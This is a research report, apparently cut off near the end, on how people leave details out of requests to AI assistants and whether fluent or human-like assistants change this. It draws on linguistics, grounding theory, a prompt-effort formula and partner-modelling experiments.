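# Do People Give Vaguer Instructions to Fluent AI Assistants, and When Should Assistants Ask?

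## Incomplete requests and how people reach shared understanding

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language. Users decide how much of what they want to put into words, and they usually leave some of it out, so the assistant has to ask or guess. This report covers whether people leave out more when the assistant speaks well, seems human or is good at its job, and how assistants should be designed to handle what is missing. Both questions rest on a few ideas from linguistics and the psychology of conversation.

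Suppose a parent types "Plan a cheap trip for my family next weekend." The request omits where the family lives, how many people are going, how old the children are, and whether anyone uses a wheelchair. It also omits whether the family has a car, whether they want one night away or two, what they enjoy, and whether the parent wants bookings or only ideas. A close friend could supply most of this from memory. For a stranger, who could supply almost none of it, the request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the planner needs to tell a good result from a bad one.

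### Missing details, double meanings and blurred boundaries

The word "family" in that request is clear, but it applies equally well to a couple with a baby and to a party of eleven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives a similar example, in which a speaker with three sisters in three cities mentions plans to visit "one of my sisters." Listeners understand every word but can't tell where the speaker is going. Linguists call this underspecification, meaning that a detail is missing and can't be recovered from the words alone. Context often supplies it. A customer who orders filet mignon in a restaurant doesn't need to say that it should be cooked, while the same order at a butcher's shop means raw meat.

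A request can also be ambiguous, meaning that it has distinct readings and the listener has to pick one. On a Wednesday, some people use "next weekend" to mean the weekend that starts in three days, and others use it to mean the one after that. Pronouns can be ambiguous too. In *Who won the last elections?*, Huang (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, "When did we become a unified country?" The model answered as if "we" meant the United States, although there was no sign of where the user lived.

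"Cheap" is vague, meaning it has a blurred boundary. Huang, following the linguist Chris Kennedy, treats coffee as "expensive" when its price reaches a threshold set by the context or the speaker's own standard. Nearly everyone would agree that beans at $1.50 a pound aren't expensive and beans at $20 are, but $9.25 is hard to judge. A vague word still carries information. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares "taller than 173 cm," which rules out every height below that figure, with "tall," which rules out none but makes greater heights more probable. Similarly, an assistant can use "under $400" to remove trips from a list, but can use "cheap" only to reorder them.

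Scholars disagree on how to classify these three. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats its two subjects as distinct kinds of uncertainty, whereas Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity whose readings are very close together. Huang uses underspecification as the umbrella term for all of them, and *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) likewise includes ambiguous words and references among its types of underspecified question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification more narrowly, saying that an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user wants solved, while an underspecified one states the problem clearly but omits facts needed to solve it.

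For an assistant, labeling the problem matters less than knowing how to fix it. A missing detail calls for an open question (how many of you are there?), an ambiguous phrase calls for a choice between readings, and a vague word calls for a number. Any of the three can leave a request underspecified in practice if context doesn't settle the matter. Huang and colleagues point out that ambiguity is usually easier to notice than a missing fact, because the competing readings are there in the words. A careful reader can see that "next weekend" is ambiguous, but nothing in the parent's sentence hints at a wheelchair.

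### Common ground and grounding

The friend does better than the stranger because of what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people hold mutually. To hold something mutually, both people must know it and each must believe the other knows it. Suppose an assistant has a stored note that the younger child gets carsick, but the parent has forgotten mentioning it. Both have this fact, but it is not common ground, so the parent can't rely on the assistant having it when deciding what to leave out.

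People build common ground as they talk, a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah," and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan's first sentence only presented the question, and that he finished asking it when Barbara accepted it by giving evidence that she understood. The standard view counts the first sentence alone as asking. In grounding, the partners continue until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes." The criterion depends on the purpose. Gossip needs little checking, but British callers who got a telephone number from directory enquiries repeated it back digit for digit more than 70% of the time. Two partners can also hold different criteria, as when a father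 keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied.

People reach shared understanding through grounding acts, and an invented phone call shows the main ones. A parent tells a travel agent, "I need a cheap trip for my family next weekend." The agent asks a clarifying question, "This coming weekend, or the one after?" The parent replies, "The one after," and the agent acknowledges this with "Right," then asks, "And how many of you are there?" The parent says there are four, including two small children. "So a double room and a twin," says the agent. "No, sorry, the kids sleep in with us," says the parent. This is a repair, which corrects a misunderstanding before either of them relies on it. The agent says, "One family room, then," and moves on to prices.

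The agent's two questions are slightly different acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, reserve "clarification" for questions that clear up something already said, and call a question that seeks further detail a follow-up. They found these acts to be much rarer in model output than in human conversation. A test they pass on for telling the two apart is to put "O.K." before the question. "O.K., how many of you are there?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "O.K., this coming weekend, or the one after?" sounds slightly off, because the speaker has claimed to understand and then shown otherwise, so it is a clarification. Work on assistants usually uses "clarifying question" more broadly, for any question the assistant asks to learn what the user wants before it acts or continues, and both of the agent's questions qualify. A model with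 a low count of clarifications in the narrow sense may therefore still ask questions.

Listeners also show understanding without doing anything special to signal it. Clark and Brennan list two such kinds of evidence, continued attention, such as eye gaze, and the relevant next turn. A person who answers a question fittingly has shown that they understood it. A typed exchange with an assistant has no eye gaze, so the user must rely almost entirely on the next turn. If a human planner answered the parent's sentence with a tidy two-day itinerary, that would be decent evidence that the planner had grasped the situation. A fluent assistant could equally have produced the same itinerary by making half a dozen unstated guesses. The parent can correct a visible guess, such as a room for three, but if the itinerary never mentions step-free access, the parent can't tell whether the assistant checked.

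The classic account of how much a speaker should say is the maxim of quantity in Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Speakers should say as much as the current purpose requires and no more, just as a mechanic's helper who is asked for four screws should hand over four, rather than two or six. Clark and Brennan object to theories in which the speaker composes a complete and flawless utterance alone, since people are short of time, make mistakes, and often don't know what the listener needs. Their alternative is the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimize their combined work. Saying something rough and letting the other person help finish it often takes less effort.

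On this account, the parent's nine-word request is a reasonable way to start rather than a lazy one, but only if the partner helps work out the details. A partner who never asks has to guess everything the request leaves open.

The effort of communicating depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking, which favors short messages. But switching speakers also takes more effort in writing, and Clark and Brennan observe that people then try to do more within a turn. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two people arranging by email to meet at a restaurant, who may need several more messages, or a phone call, before either can treat the plan as settled.

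In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian speakers chat in English with a chatbot on three consecutive days and analyzed the 96 conversations turn by turn. Participants started with differing assumptions about what they shared with the bot and revised them as they talked, changing how direct they were and how they repaired misunderstandings. So people bring a partner model (a set of beliefs about how well the other party can communicate and understand) to conversations with chatbots too, and they update it. Because the study had no less fluent bot for comparison, it doesn't show which property of the chatbot participants were responding to.

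### Fluency, human-likeness and capability

At least three qualities of an assistant can impress its user, and people confuse them with one another. Fluency is smooth, coherent language. Human-likeness is how closely the assistant resembles a person. It may invite anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits, such as understanding, to something that is not human. Capability is how well the assistant does the task.

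*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to accomplish things in the world. In the human brain, a specialized network supports formal competence and does not handle logical or social reasoning. Language models became good at form first, and consistent functional performance was harder to reach. They have since become far more capable, but the distinction still applies, because a fluent paragraph about train times is not evidence that the times are correct.

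An AI system can also seem more human without being more capable. In Jones and Bergen's (2025) *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at once, then decided which was the human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted, slangy young person, but in only 36% without that persona. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was judged human in 23% of its games and GPT-4o, also without the persona, in 21%, although ELIZA is far less capable. These judges were trying to spot the machine, whereas ordinary users already know they are talking to one, so what convinced the judges may differ from what makes a user feel understood.

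Polished writing can also be less human-like. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used ratings of conversational traits from 557 of Jones and Bergen's games to fit a statistical model that predicted which partners were human. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight, followed by small typos, while natural, idiomatic phrasing had a negative weight. The individual weights are not very reliable because the traits overlap and the data come from a single source. Still, when the researchers trained models to increase the resulting score, people more often found them human-like, and performance on other benchmarks stayed largely the same. The Turing test prompt in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) already instructs a chatbot to make occasional typos, correct itself and hesitate.

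This is why a study of one property does not establish the effects of the others. If people write shorter requests to a modern assistant than to an old phone bot, the cause could be the modern assistant's greater fluency, human-likeness or capability. To isolate fluency, a researcher would have to make the wording less fluent while keeping the answers the same, and to isolate human-likeness, they would have to add or remove a persona on a single model. Capability is harder to isolate because users respond to the ability they believe an assistant has, and that belief may come from its fluency.

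### Vaguer than what, and by what measure

This report uses "vaguer" in its everyday sense of less fully specified. Asking whether people are vaguer with fluent assistants therefore requires a comparison.

Requests to an assistant can be compared with requests to a person, a search engine or a weaker assistant. A parent might text a sister "Sort out something cheap for us next weekend?" and be understood, because the sister knows the family. A message to an assistant could be fuller than that and still fall short, since the assistant shares less background. The choice of person also matters, because a travel agent knows much less about the family than a sister does. Almost any full sentence gives more detail than a search query such as "cheap family weekend breaks," but a gap in the query does less damage because the search engine returns a page of links and the user chooses among them. Only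 the comparison with a weaker assistant, given the same task by similar people, bears directly on whether better assistants lead people to give less detail, and its result need not match the others. People could easily tell an assistant less than they would tell a travel agent, more than they would type into a search box, and exactly as much as they would tell a worse assistant. A finding that most requests to assistants omit something does not show whether they are vaguer than requests to any of these.

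Researchers also need a way to measure specification, and the obvious measures disagree. Message length is the easiest to collect but the weakest, because it varies for reasons unrelated to completeness. Clark and Brennan note that people use more words when speaking than when typing, and that faster typists use more words. Readers' ratings of clarity miss omissions like "one of my sisters", which are clear but incomplete.

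The share of requirements stated is a better measure of how complete a request is. Suppose a good plan for a family trip depends on the dates, the travelers, the starting point, the means of transport, the budget and what the children like. "May 14–16, 2 adults, kids 4 and 9, from Boston by train, $500 max, animals" covers all six in fifteen words, though many readers would call it curt. Another parent could write two hundred friendly words about how tired everyone is and how badly the last holiday went, and never mention that one of the travelers uses a wheelchair. But somebody has to draw up the list of requirements and may miss something important, as the six above miss the wheelchair. A plain share also gives every requirement equal weight, so leaving out the wheelchair counts as no worse than leaving out a fondness for animals.

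Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by using closed puzzles, in which the rules fix what is relevant. They count *k*, the smallest number of unknown facts that together guarantee an answer. If an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, then *k* is three, because guaranteeing an answer requires knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. This is the worst case; if the animal is a shark, knowing that it has gills is enough. The count is exact, but it measures how many facts are missing rather than the share stated, and it cannot be computed for a family holiday, which has no fixed rules. For everyday requests, the user has to supply the list of requirements and may discover some of them only after seeing the first itinerary.

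## How people decide how much to say

Anyone who writes a request has to judge how much the reader can work out without being told. Leaving things out is often sensible, because writing takes effort and a reader who already knows the background doesn't need it explained. But experiments on human conversation show that people make this judgment badly, usually by expecting readers and listeners to work out too much.

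### Why leaving things out can be efficient

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that when context carries information about meaning, an efficient communication system will look ambiguous out of context. They disagree with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who took ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

Their first argument comes from information theory, which measures a listener's uncertainty in bits. If *P(m)* is the probability that the speaker means *m*, the uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ *P(m)* log₂ *P(m)*. Suppose the parent planning a weekend trip could be leaving from any of four cities. A stranger who thinks them equally likely has two bits of uncertainty. An assistant that knows the family's address has none, and one that has narrowed it down to two cities, at odds of nine to one, has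 about half a bit. Informative context always lowers uncertainty on average, so an efficient message supplies only what is still missing and will look incomplete to a reader without the context.

The second argument is that reusing easy words saves effort. Some words are easier to say and understand than others, and if two meanings rarely come up in the same situation, one easy word can serve for both. A "run" can be a score in baseball or a tear in a pair of tights, and hardly anyone confuses the two. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent words had more meanings in word lists for English, German and Dutch. That evidence is about how vocabularies develop, so the first argument bears more directly on what a parent leaves out of a message.

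Speakers sometimes need to say more to be understood. Pilots say "Bravo" instead of "B" because listeners easily mishear single letters over a noisy radio. In most conversation, though, it is better to be brief. Piantadosi and colleagues explain why by quoting the linguist Stephen Levinson: "inference is cheap, articulation expensive." Speakers waste effort when they express a distinction the listener could have inferred.

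This reasoning assumes that the speaker and listener use words in much the same way and are equally good at using context. It also justifies leaving out only what the context supplies, since any other information left out is lost. The parent can safely omit the departure city if the assistant has the address, but not the wheelchair if nothing on record mentions it. The shortest message also isn't always the least work. The linguist George Zipf imagined a language in which speakers say "ba" for everything, but later critics noted that the speaker would then have to clear up the confusion.

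Speakers adjust what they say to what they think a listener knows, which linguists call audience design. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, cite an experiment by Isaacs and Clark in which people describing postcards of New York used bare place names with partners they believed to be New Yorkers and fuller descriptions with everyone else. In Wu and Cai's model, a speaker weighs how well a particular partner will understand the message against the effort of producing it. This explains why people say more to partners they consider less competent, for example by using full descriptions instead of pronouns with young children. The model separates how reliably a partner connects words with meanings from how much the partner knows. A parent could be right to think an assistant excellent at understanding language and still overestimate what it knows about the family.

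Shared history also shortens messages. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had one person tell another how to arrange twelve abstract figures in each of six rounds. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. A figure that had needed a long description became "the ice skater." The short name worked because both partners remembered settling on it. Someone who joined in the sixth round would have found it vague, and an assistant with no memory of earlier sessions starts each session in the same position.

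### Overestimating the listener

The saving depends on judging the listener correctly. For *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences so as to convey one particular meaning, and then to estimate whether the listener had understood it. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives the details. Forty pairs took part. Twelve of the sentences had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun," and four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter." Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39% of the time. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, yet 80% of them overestimated how often they got through, according to Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*

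Speakers may overestimate how well they are understood partly because they can't set aside what they know. A speaker who means that Angela had the gun hears a telling pause in the sentence that the listener doesn't. But Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who knew the intended meaning, and these overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well listeners understood. The act of speaking seems to matter too, and Keysar compares its effect to the false confidence of people who pick their own lottery numbers. If the same holds for written requests, a colleague who knew everything the parent wanted might notice sooner than the parent that the request leaves out the wheelchair.

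Lau and colleagues found a larger gap in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022). They sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and gave them twelve phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair or anger that someone was half an hour late. Speakers thought their listeners had understood 70% of the time, but listeners had understood only 44% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Listeners thought they were right 85% of the time. In 61% of cases both partners thought they had succeeded, so neither had any reason to check, but they were wrong in about half of those cases.

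The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers had predicted that such listeners would understand them half the time, but the listeners understood 35% of the time. So speakers do lower their expectations for a listener with an obvious disadvantage, but not far enough.

These experiments test ambiguous phrases, not missing details, and the listener can't reply. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* applies its results directly to one-way messages such as emails and voicemails, and only tentatively to conversation, where people can repair misunderstandings. A request to an assistant is one-way until the answer arrives. Even then, feedback can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe how Y. Bassok tried to book a flight by phone. The travel agent asked for his first initial, heard "Y" as "why," and explained that she needed it for the reservation.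 He cleared that up and spelled out his surname, but the agent took the last two letters, "O.K.," for agreement and issued the ticket to Y. Bass.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

People expect to communicate better with those they know well. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *The closeness-communication bias*. In two of their experiments, speakers read ten ambiguous phrases aloud, trying to convey one of four possible meanings for each, while everyone sat facing away from one another. Sixty students took part with a close friend, and 24 couples, married for 14 years on average, took part together. Each speaker addressed their friend or spouse and two strangers at once, then guessed how many phrases each listener had understood.

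Speakers expected their friends and spouses to do much better than strangers. Spouses did not do significantly better, and friends did only slightly better, by a margin that could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The popular summary that people communicate no better with friends than with strangers therefore fits the results for spouses more closely than those for friends. Both experiments clearly show that speakers overestimated their success more with people they were close to.

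A third experiment looked at listeners. A director told a partner to move objects around a grid in which five slots were hidden from the director's view. When the director asked for "the mouse," for example, the partner might see a computer mouse that both could see and a toy mouse that only the partner could see. Partners grabbed the hidden object on 24% of trials when a friend was directing and on 15% when a stranger was. Eye tracking showed that they were about equally likely to glance at the hidden object with friends and strangers, but slower to correct themselves with a friend. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people pay close attention to a stranger's point of view because they expect it to differ from their own, and pay less attention to a friend's.

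A friend could still plan the family's weekend better than a stranger could, because the friend knows about the wheelchair. Knowing a spouse's habits was of little help in the experiment because the experimenters assigned the meanings. The danger is that people who are close in one respect assume they share knowledge in another. Savitsky and colleagues give the example of a chef and sous-chef, who may understand each other with a raised eyebrow in the kitchen and then expect the same to work elsewhere.

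Superficial familiarity can have a similar effect. Ren and colleagues had Italian speakers listen either to Spanish, which resembles Italian, or to a Chinese dialect, and pick the speaker's intention from four options. Both groups read a translation of each sentence, but those who heard Spanish overestimated their understanding more. This study tested only listeners, and none of these studies involved a machine, so we need separate evidence to tell whether a fluent assistant makes its users overconfident in the same way.

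### A formula for effort

If the user's judgment were perfect, would a better assistant lead to shorter requests? Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, provide a simple model that helps answer this. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity to turn prompts into good output, *s* is the user's skill at prompting, and *x* is the effort the user puts into writing and refining the prompt. With no effort, quality is zero. Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and quality can approach 1 but never reach it. Effort costs *k* per unit, so the user chooses the *x* that makes Q − *kx* as large as possible.

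The user should stop when one more unit of effort would add only as much quality as it costs. The rate at which effort adds quality is θ*s* exp(−θ*sx*). Setting this equal to *k* and solving for *x* gives the best effort:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

This holds as long as θ*s* is greater than *k*; otherwise even the first word isn't worth writing. Putting x* back into the first formula gives a quality of 1 − *k*/(θ*s*), which always rises when the model improves.

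Jahani and colleagues say only that the best effort "may change" with a better model, so we calculated the direction of the change ourselves from their formula. Differentiating x* with respect to θ gives (1 − ln(θ*s*/*k*)) / (θ²*s*). This is positive when θ*s*/*k* is below *e* (about 2.72), so a better model makes more effort worthwhile below that point and less above it. The table shows one case of each for a user with skill *s* = 1.

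| Cost of effort, k | Model capacity, θ | θs/k | Best effort, x* | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 80 | 5.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 1.23 | 0.63 |

When each unit of effort is a small burden, the user of the weaker model already reaches 98% of the maximum quality. An upgrade can add little more, so the user takes most of its benefit as saved work. Keeping up the old effort of 7.8 would have raised quality to 99.8%, but the last percentage point wasn't worth the extra effort. When each unit of effort is a large burden, the user of the weaker model stops at 40%. The better model achieves more per unit of effort, so it becomes worth putting in more. In this mathematical model, an upgrade draws more effort only from people whose quality had been below 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

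Jahani and colleagues assume that *k* is close to zero, which implies that their users should put in less effort with a stronger model. But in their image-generation experiments, people wrote longer prompts for the stronger model. This doesn't quite contradict the formula, which Jahani and colleagues offer as an illustration rather than a literal description of those tasks.

The formula also leaves out a good assistant's ability to fill gaps unaided. It gives a blank prompt zero quality, however capable the model. Suppose instead that the assistant can reach a quality of *g* from context alone, and effort only closes the remaining distance. The best effort becomes ln((1 − *g*)θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*), which falls as *g* rises. In the expensive case, if the upgrade from 0.5 to 0.8 also raised *g* from 0 to 0.3, the best effort would drop from 1.02 to 0.78 instead of rising to 1.23. Better instruction-following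 can therefore encourage longer requests, but better guessing encourages shorter ones, and real upgrades usually improve both.

Theory thus allows either answer, so the question has to be settled by measurement for each assistant and task. Measuring effort alone isn't enough, because a practiced user who has learned which details matter might spend less time on a request and still leave out less. Users also act on their own estimate of θ, and the experiments on speakers suggest that such estimates are often too optimistic.

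### Omissions that have nothing to do with effort

The formula describes a user who knows what to say and decides whether saying it is worth the effort, but many omissions happen for other reasons. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues use "envisioning" to mean turning a goal into a clear intention and then into a prompt. They say a user may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, or what to expect from its output.

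The parent may not have decided between a lake and a city, and may not discover a dislike of long drives until an itinerary includes one. Even a careful first message couldn't have included that preference. The parent may also know a fact without realizing that the planner needs it. The family has lived with the wheelchair for years and chooses step-free places out of habit, so the parent doesn't think of it as a requirement. A parent who isn't sure whether the assistant can check train times or only suggest destinations can't tell whether to mention the nearest station.

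Other gaps are deliberate. The parent may be happy for the assistant to choose any museum, in which case nothing is missing. Or the parent may prefer not to tell a company about a child's disability. These requests can look identical because they all just leave something out.

The remedy depends on why the parent left a detail out. Dictating takes less effort than typing, so a parent who dictates may mention the children's ages, which they knew but didn't bother to type. They are less likely to mention the wheelchair without being asked about access. A parent who hasn't yet formed a preference may not be able to answer a question about it, but can look at two rough itineraries and say which is worse.

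## Whether fluent or human-like assistants change what people say

Users may leave out details an assistant needs if its fluent language makes it seem to understand more than it does. This argument assumes that fluent language raises people's estimate of how much an assistant understands, and that people with a higher estimate say less. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly with scripted partners in simple picture games, and have found mixed support for each.

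### How beliefs about a machine form and change

Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) write in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* that people begin with a global partner model, which they build from stereotypes, experience with similar partners and early cues such as an accent. If the effort seems worthwhile, they then develop a local model of the particular partner. A parent who has only talked to automated phone lines might start with "cheap family trip" and switch to full sentences once the assistant has handled one.

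In the three-day chatbot study by Dombi and colleagues, one student revised their idea of what the bot could understand within a few minutes. The student told the bot that it wasn't very quick and sarcastically called it "Einstein," which the bot apparently took for the name of the student's cat. More sarcasm didn't help, so the student asked outright, "Can we switch subjects?" Another student, tired of hearing about stand-up comedy, kept dropping hints, but the bot kept recommending the same comedian.

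For a long time, researchers inferred partner models from the way people spoke. If people simplified their sentences for a computer, researchers concluded that they considered it a poor listener. But when the wording is the only evidence of a belief, nobody can check whether the belief caused the wording. Doyle and colleagues therefore developed a separate measure, in which respondents rate a partner on 18 scales between opposite words. Nine scales cover competence and dependability (such as "capable–incapable" and "precise–vague"), six cover human-likeness (such as "warm–cold" and "life-like–tool-like"), and three cover communicative flexibility (such as "interpretive–literal").

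The researchers started with 51 word pairs, shortened the list using answers from 390 people, then checked and shortened it again with two further groups of 117 and 254. Scores were fairly stable when people answered again after 4 and 12 weeks. Because competence and human-likeness have separate scores, an experimenter can see whether a new voice makes an assistant seem more able, more human or both. However, the questionnaire was made for voice interfaces, and no item directly covers whether the partner could work out what a user leaves out of a request; the closest is "interpretive–literal".

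### Basic and advanced computers

In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) varied what people believed about their partner and measured how often they reused the partner's words, such as switching from their usual "sofa" to "couch" because the partner had said "couch". People did this more when they thought the partner was a computer than when they thought it was a human, and more when the computer seemed less capable. The researchers concluded that copying depends partly on beliefs about how well the partner can communicate.

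This supports the idea that people make more allowances for a weak listener. It doesn't show that they tell a strong listener less, because "couch" and "sofa" carry the same information. A parent who copies an assistant's wording could still fail to mention the wheelchair.

In Loy and Demberg's (2023) *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, participants heard a partner say things like "Give me the stapler on the left" when there were two staplers and the partner sat across the table, so "left" could mean either side. In one experiment, every partner was a computer. Half had an outdated start-up window and a crude synthetic voice, and the others had a modern window and a better voice. Participants found the modern computer easier to understand and were more likely to interpret "left" from their own side of the table. The share who did so consistently was 20% higher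 than with the outdated one.

Loy and Demberg argue that people leave perspective-taking to a partner who seems able to do it. The same reasoning predicts vaguer requests to a better assistant, but their participants were following requests, not making them. For evidence about speakers, they cite a 2005 study by Kerstin Fischer in which people gave directions to a robot. People nearly always described things from the robot's viewpoint when it couldn't talk, but some used their own when it could. This study fits the argument about fluency better, although a talking robot differs from a silent one in more than fluency.

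Seeing a computer as a partner can have the opposite effect. In a 2023 experiment by Paola Peña and colleagues, participants named objects in a grid for a partner to find, and some squares were visible only to the participant. If the target is a small bone and only the participant can see a second, larger one, "the bone" is enough for the partner, and a participant who says "the small bone" is speaking egocentrically, from their own viewpoint. According to the team's announcement of the results, *IJHCS article published!* (2023), people who saw the computer more as a tool spoke more egocentrically, while those who saw it as a dialogue partner behaved much as people do with other people.

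Users may therefore give less consideration to an assistant that seems capable and more to one that seems like a partner, and many current assistants seem to be both. The grid game also shows that egocentric speech isn't always vague. Participants who forgot what their partner could see added an unnecessary word, whereas a parent who forgets what an assistant knows says too little. Counting egocentric descriptions therefore doesn't show how many descriptions were incomplete.

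People's stated beliefs about a machine may also not match how they treat it. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) showed 40 people sets of three objects, each with a one-word message presented as coming from ChatGPT. In a typical case, the message was "red," and the set included a red square and a red circle. Participants knew that ChatGPT could have sent "circle" but not "square." A sensible sender who meant the circle would have sent "circle," so "red" suggests the square.

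Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one ChatGPT meant. On average they gave the square about 60, while guessing between the two red objects would give it 50. In an earlier study with the same game, people gave it 71 when they thought the sender was an adult and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old. Yet most participants told Mayn and colleagues afterward that ChatGPT was very likely capable of this reasoning. They may have believed that it could reason this way without expecting it to do so for their benefit. These participants, too, were interpreting messages rather than writing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will say less to an assistant because they rate its understanding higher.

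### Human-like voices

People seem to think more highly of a machine with a more human-like voice. In an experiment described in *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, people rated a robotic synthetic voice as less competent, more basic and less flexible than a more human-like one. But when people talked with computers that used these voices, the type of voice did not affect how much they copied the computer's words or sentence structures.

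Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, directly measured how much detail people gave. In three experiments, each with 91 to 93 people analyzed, participants and a partner took turns describing one of four shapes so that the other could pick it out. The partner was always a script, which the experimenters presented as either a human or a computer. A description counted as redundant if it included an unneeded detail, such as "blue square" when there was only one square. It counted as under-informative if, like an underspecified request, it left out a needed detail, such as "square" when there were two.

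In the first two experiments the partner typed. In the third it spoke, and the "human" had a natural-sounding voice while the "computer" had the same voice processed to sound robotic. Participants rated the natural-sounding partner as more competent, at 6.64 out of 7 against 6.16, whereas their ratings of the typed partners had not differed significantly. Under-informative descriptions were about equally common with both voices, which suggests that thinking a partner was more competent did not lead people to leave out what a listener needs.

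The game may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In the third experiment, only about 7% of responses were under-informative or wrong, and people who saw two squares could easily see that "square" wasn't enough. In real requests, however, users often leave out details they haven't thought of. The experiment also changed the voice and the label together, so it doesn't show the effect of the voice alone.

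Dunn and Cai did find that people who rated their speaking partner as more competent gave fewer unneeded details, but only when the partner never gave such details itself. This is a correlation, and it concerns only details the partner could do without. But it is the closest any of these picture games comes to showing that people say less to a machine they think more highly of.

The partner's way of describing things had a much larger effect. Across the three experiments, participants included unneeded details in about 61% of their descriptions when the partner always did so, and in about 17% when it never did. In the second experiment, the partner described orange and green shapes in light and dark shades, while the participants described large and small shapes in red and blue. The effect was about as strong, so participants weren't just repeating the partner's adjectives. If people treat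 assistants the same way, an assistant that describes things in detail may get more detailed requests, whatever its users think of its abilities.

People can also say less when they have a low opinion of a listener. Dunn and Cai cite a 2020 study by Bannon and colleagues in which speakers used fewer adjectives when describing an object to a computer than to a person, presumably because they thought the computer would process short phrases more easily. Many people learned to talk to early voice assistants in the same way, and a more fluent assistant could lead them to say more.

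### A fluent voice and a hesitating one

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, ran the closest test of fluency itself. Sixty-one people in Ireland played a version of the grid game online with a voice agent, and the analysis covers 56 of them. The agent spoke fluently to 30 and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other 26. Both versions used recorded synthetic speech modeled on a man's spontaneous Irish English. Participants took 30 turns naming an object for the agent to find and picking out an object it had named, and they got no feedback on whether they had chosen correctly.

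Participants filled in the questionnaire by Doyle and colleagues before and after the game. The two groups gave similar ratings for competence and dependability before the game. Afterward, these ratings had clearly fallen for the fluent agent but barely changed for the hesitating one. Ratings of human-likeness and flexibility showed no significant effect.

This is the opposite of what the fluency argument predicts, and it surprised the researchers, who expected people to take hesitation as a sign of difficulty. They suggest that hesitating may have seemed appropriate in a game where each player could see only part of the grid. A partner that never hesitated may have seemed less aware of the situation.

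Jacka and colleagues then counted how often participants said "small" or an equivalent. When there were two objects of a kind, the target was always the smaller one. If both players could see two bones, for example, a description without "small" was underspecified because it fit either bone. Participants used the word about equally often with the fluent and hesitating agents, so the experiment gives no sign that they left out more necessary detail for the fluent one.

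The results are less clear for trials where only the participant could see the larger bone, and "small" therefore gave the agent no useful information. Participants seemed to add the word more often for the hesitating agent, but the estimates were so imprecise that there may be no difference. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. People might add "small" because they have stopped thinking about what the agent can see, or because the agent sounds unsure and they want to help.

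The study had at most 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only large differences. It also excluded descriptions that included a location, such as "bottom left hand corner," even though people can also use location to tell two rings apart. Hesitation at the start of a phrase is only one small part of fluency. A typed assistant never says "um," so its users have to judge its fluency by how well its sentences are put together and whether they make sense.

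### Formal and casual chatbots

Two equally fluent chatbots can still differ in style. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, tested whether a formal or a casual chatbot got better answers from people about flossing their teeth. A formula based on parts of speech served as the measure of formality:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

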